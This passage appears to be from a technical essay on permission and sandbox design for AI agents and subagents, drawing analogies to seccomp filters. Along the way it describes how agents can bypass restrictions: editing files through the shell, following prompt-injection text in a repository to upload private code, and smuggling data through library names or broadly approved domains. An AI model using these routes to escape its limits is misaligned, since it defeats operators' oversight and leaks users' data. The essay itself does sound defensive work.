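It also has to check what an action does, because a tool's name is a poor guide. One of Anthropic's example subagents has tools for reading, searching and running shell commands but none for editing, yet it can still change files through the shell. OpenCode's "plan" agent has the same gap, because its rules deny ordinary file edits but allow shell commands. Like a filter that blocks `open` but not `openat`, both agents' restrictions leave another way to do the same thing.

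An operating-system sandbox closes this gap for local commands, because it applies to the running process no matter what the command is called. It can't do this for remote services, because when an agent sends an instruction to a company's email system, the local kernel handles only the network connection. The email system, like any service a filtered process can contact, needs its own checks, and these have to identify the agent as well as the user.

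Outside enforcement also can't prevent bad decisions that involve only permitted actions. A subagent allowed to edit a file can fill it with errors without failing a permission check.

### Permissions that can only narrow

Seccomp guarantees narrowing because the kernel ranks every verdict and takes the lowest. A platform can use set intersection in the same way for lists of tools, folders or hosts:

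```
subagent's permissions = parent's permissions ∩ requested permissions
```

*DelegateGuard* (2026) applies this idea to a grant, a record of what an agent may do. An agent can pass on a new grant only if it meets five conditions:

1. Its purpose is the same as the parent's or falls under it.
2. Its data labels, which specify the kinds of data it covers, are among the parent's.
3. Its permitted operations are among the parent's.
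4. Its permitted destinations for data are among the parent's.
5. It allows fewer further levels of delegation.

Suppose an agent may summarize confidential contracts and send the summaries to the user or to internal systems. It can create a formatting subagent that sends text only to the user. If it requests a subagent that can also send data to an outside web address, the system refuses before the subagent receives any work.

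*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) adds limits on budgets and time. If a parent has $10 left and starts two subagents at once, their combined budgets must not exceed $10. Intersection can't enforce this, because each subagent could have a $10 limit, which is no looser than the parent's, and together they could spend $20. The platform needs a shared running total, which seccomp filters cannot keep.

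The rule also requires a way to compare two permissions. *The Agent Operating System* gives the example that reading one customer case is narrower than reading all support records. A computer can check this only if someone has defined how cases relate to records. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) finds that how permissions are ordered by breadth still depends on the subject area, and that access to resources is easier to constrain than everything an agent might do.

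There is also less agreement on narrowing than the number of recent proposals suggests. *Authorization Architectures* calls narrowing a design intuition shared by a few early sources, not a settled consensus.

Parts of Claude Code already work this way. Any settings file can add an entry that denies sandboxed commands access to a credential, and no other file can remove it. By contrast, Claude Code combines lists of allowed paths from different files, so each new entry can widen access unless an administrator has locked the list.

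### Instructions have no minimum

Many limits on agents are sentences in a prompt, and there is no defined way to take the stricter of two sentences. Suppose a parent agent's instructions include "do not share this with anyone outside the company", and the parent tells its subagent, "For this project, our contractors count as part of the company." The second sentence adds to the first, but it permits more sharing because it redefines "the company". A new seccomp filter can't redefine the terms of an older one.

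Purposes cause a similar difficulty. *DelegateGuard* can compare them because it names them in a hierarchy, with `contract.summarize/format` under `contract.summarize`. This prevents a summarizing agent from creating a subagent for an unrelated purpose, but it doesn't prove that the subagent's actions serve the stated purpose. A subagent that may read contracts and write to the user could include a confidential clause that nobody asked for, because sending it uses the same permitted operation as sending a proper summary. Similarly, a seccomp filter that allows `write` allows the call whether the data is a report or a stolen key.

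Instructions can still influence what an agent tries to do, but any constraint that must hold even when the agent misunderstands or ignores them needs to be a rule about operations and resources.

### Referring decisions to a supervisor

When a Codex agent needs to go beyond its sandbox, it asks for approval, by default from the user. The user can instead assign eligible requests to a reviewer agent. If the review fails or times out, the action doesn't run. In sessions where nobody can answer, the action fails and the parent receives the error, much as a filtered system call fails when its supervisor is gone.

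Whoever approves a subagent's request for a permission must have the authority to grant it. A parent without network access can't grant that access to a subagent, so *The Agent Operating System* requires a new grant from an independent authority when a subagent needs more permissions than its parent has.

A seccomp supervisor's reply applies to one system call. In Claude Code, if the user answers a background subagent's request with an approval that lasts for the session, every agent in the session can gain access, including the parent. To keep an approval narrow, a platform would have to tie it to one agent and one action, with a time limit where needed. *Risks and Controls* similarly recommends a new check for each privileged action, especially after a delay or a handoff.

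Approvals can also suffer from a check-to-use race. Suppose a user approves running `deploy.sh` outside the sandbox, and another subagent edits the script before it starts. The approved name now runs different commands. Anthropic warns that Claude can edit such a script if the file is in the working directory, and advises the user to review it when the prompt appears. A safer platform would copy the script, show the user the copy, and run that copy if the user approves.

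Supervisors may also miss attempts because, as with stacked filters, an inner rule that blocks an action first can keep the request from reaching the outer supervisor.

### A subagent asks for network access

Suppose a parent agent can read a repository and write to one folder, but has no network access. It starts a subagent to check whether the project's libraries are up to date. The subagent requests permission to read the repository and use the network.

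| Rule | Subagent's permissions | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Intersection | Read the repository | It can list the current versions but can't look up new ones. |
| Replacement | Read the repository, use the network | It can finish the task, but it can also send the repository elsewhere. |
| Supervisor approval | Read the repository, plus whatever the supervisor approves | The result depends on the answer. |

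Under intersection, the subagent also loses write permission because it didn't request it. It has to report that the task is incomplete, and the parent can't help because it has no network access either.

Replacing the parent's permissions creates a danger that isn't obvious from either list. The parent could read private code but not send it anywhere, while the subagent can do both. If a file in the repository contains hidden instructions aimed at AI agents (an attack known as prompt injection), the subagent might follow them and upload the code.

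A supervisor has several choices besides refusing. For example, it could look up the library versions itself and return only the results, like a seccomp supervisor that does the work from its own copy of the arguments. It would have to check the request carefully, because a subagent could hide part of the code in the name of a library.

The supervisor could also allow a connection to one host for one command. Claude Code does this in its "auto" mode, where a second model reviews the hosts a command needs and the permission ends with the command. This is much narrower than general network access, but the approved host could still receive private data. Anthropic warns that allowing broad domains such as `github.com` can let data leak this way.

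In a fourth arrangement, the subagent gets network access but cannot read the repository. This is arguably safer than giving it both kinds of access, but intersection still rules it out because the parent has no network access to pass on. Someone with both permissions would have to start the two agents separately and decide what may pass between them.

Wang and Zheng support this arrangement for processes. In Sandlock, one stage of a task can read private data without network access, and another can use the network without access to that data. They add that the sandbox controls what each stage can do but not what the first sends to the second. In the example, the parent could paste the private code into the subagent's task description, so the supervisor would have to limit that message to something like a list of library names and versions.

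### What would permanent limits cost?

A permanent limit helps against prompt injection because the agent cannot remove it, however persuasive the hidden instructions are. The attacker would have to find a way around the limit or convince a supervisor. If the agent could lift the limit when that seemed sensible, the protection would depend on the agent's judgment, which the instructions could mislead.

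Because seccomp filters can't be removed, operators have to restart a process to correct a filter that is too strict. Coding agents can make this less disruptive because they start a new process for each command. In Claude Code, a change to the sandbox's file rules applies to the next command without a session restart. A running command keeps its limits, but the operator can adjust them for later commands. The settings then need strong protection, since anyone who can edit them can loosen the sandbox.

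*The Agent Operating System* suggests putting an expiry date on permissions that operators may need to withdraw. A disconnected subagent might not receive a message cancelling its permission, but a short-lived permission ends anyway. An add-only system could safely let permissions expire, because this only narrows what an agent can do, but not restrictions, whose expiry would widen it.

Permanent limits also add up. Suppose an agent works under five layers, set by the container, the company, the project, the parent and the subagent's own definition. Each layer independently blocks 2% of the operations that the agent legitimately needs. The share that all five allow is:

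```
0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 ≈ 0.904
```

About 90% of the needed operations remain permitted. If a task requires 20 such operations, and the blocks are also independent across operations, the chance that all of them work is 0.904 to the power of 20, or about 13%. These numbers are illustrative. Real layers often block the same operations, which would reduce the loss, and an agent can sometimes find another permitted way to do its task.

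Still, small errors in each layer can make the whole stack frustrating to use, and people may respond by turning layers off. Claude Code lets users exclude commands that don't work in its sandbox, such as `docker`, and an excluded command runs with the user's full access. Operators could avoid some of this frustration by running a new layer in log-only mode first, as seccomp's "log" verdict allows.
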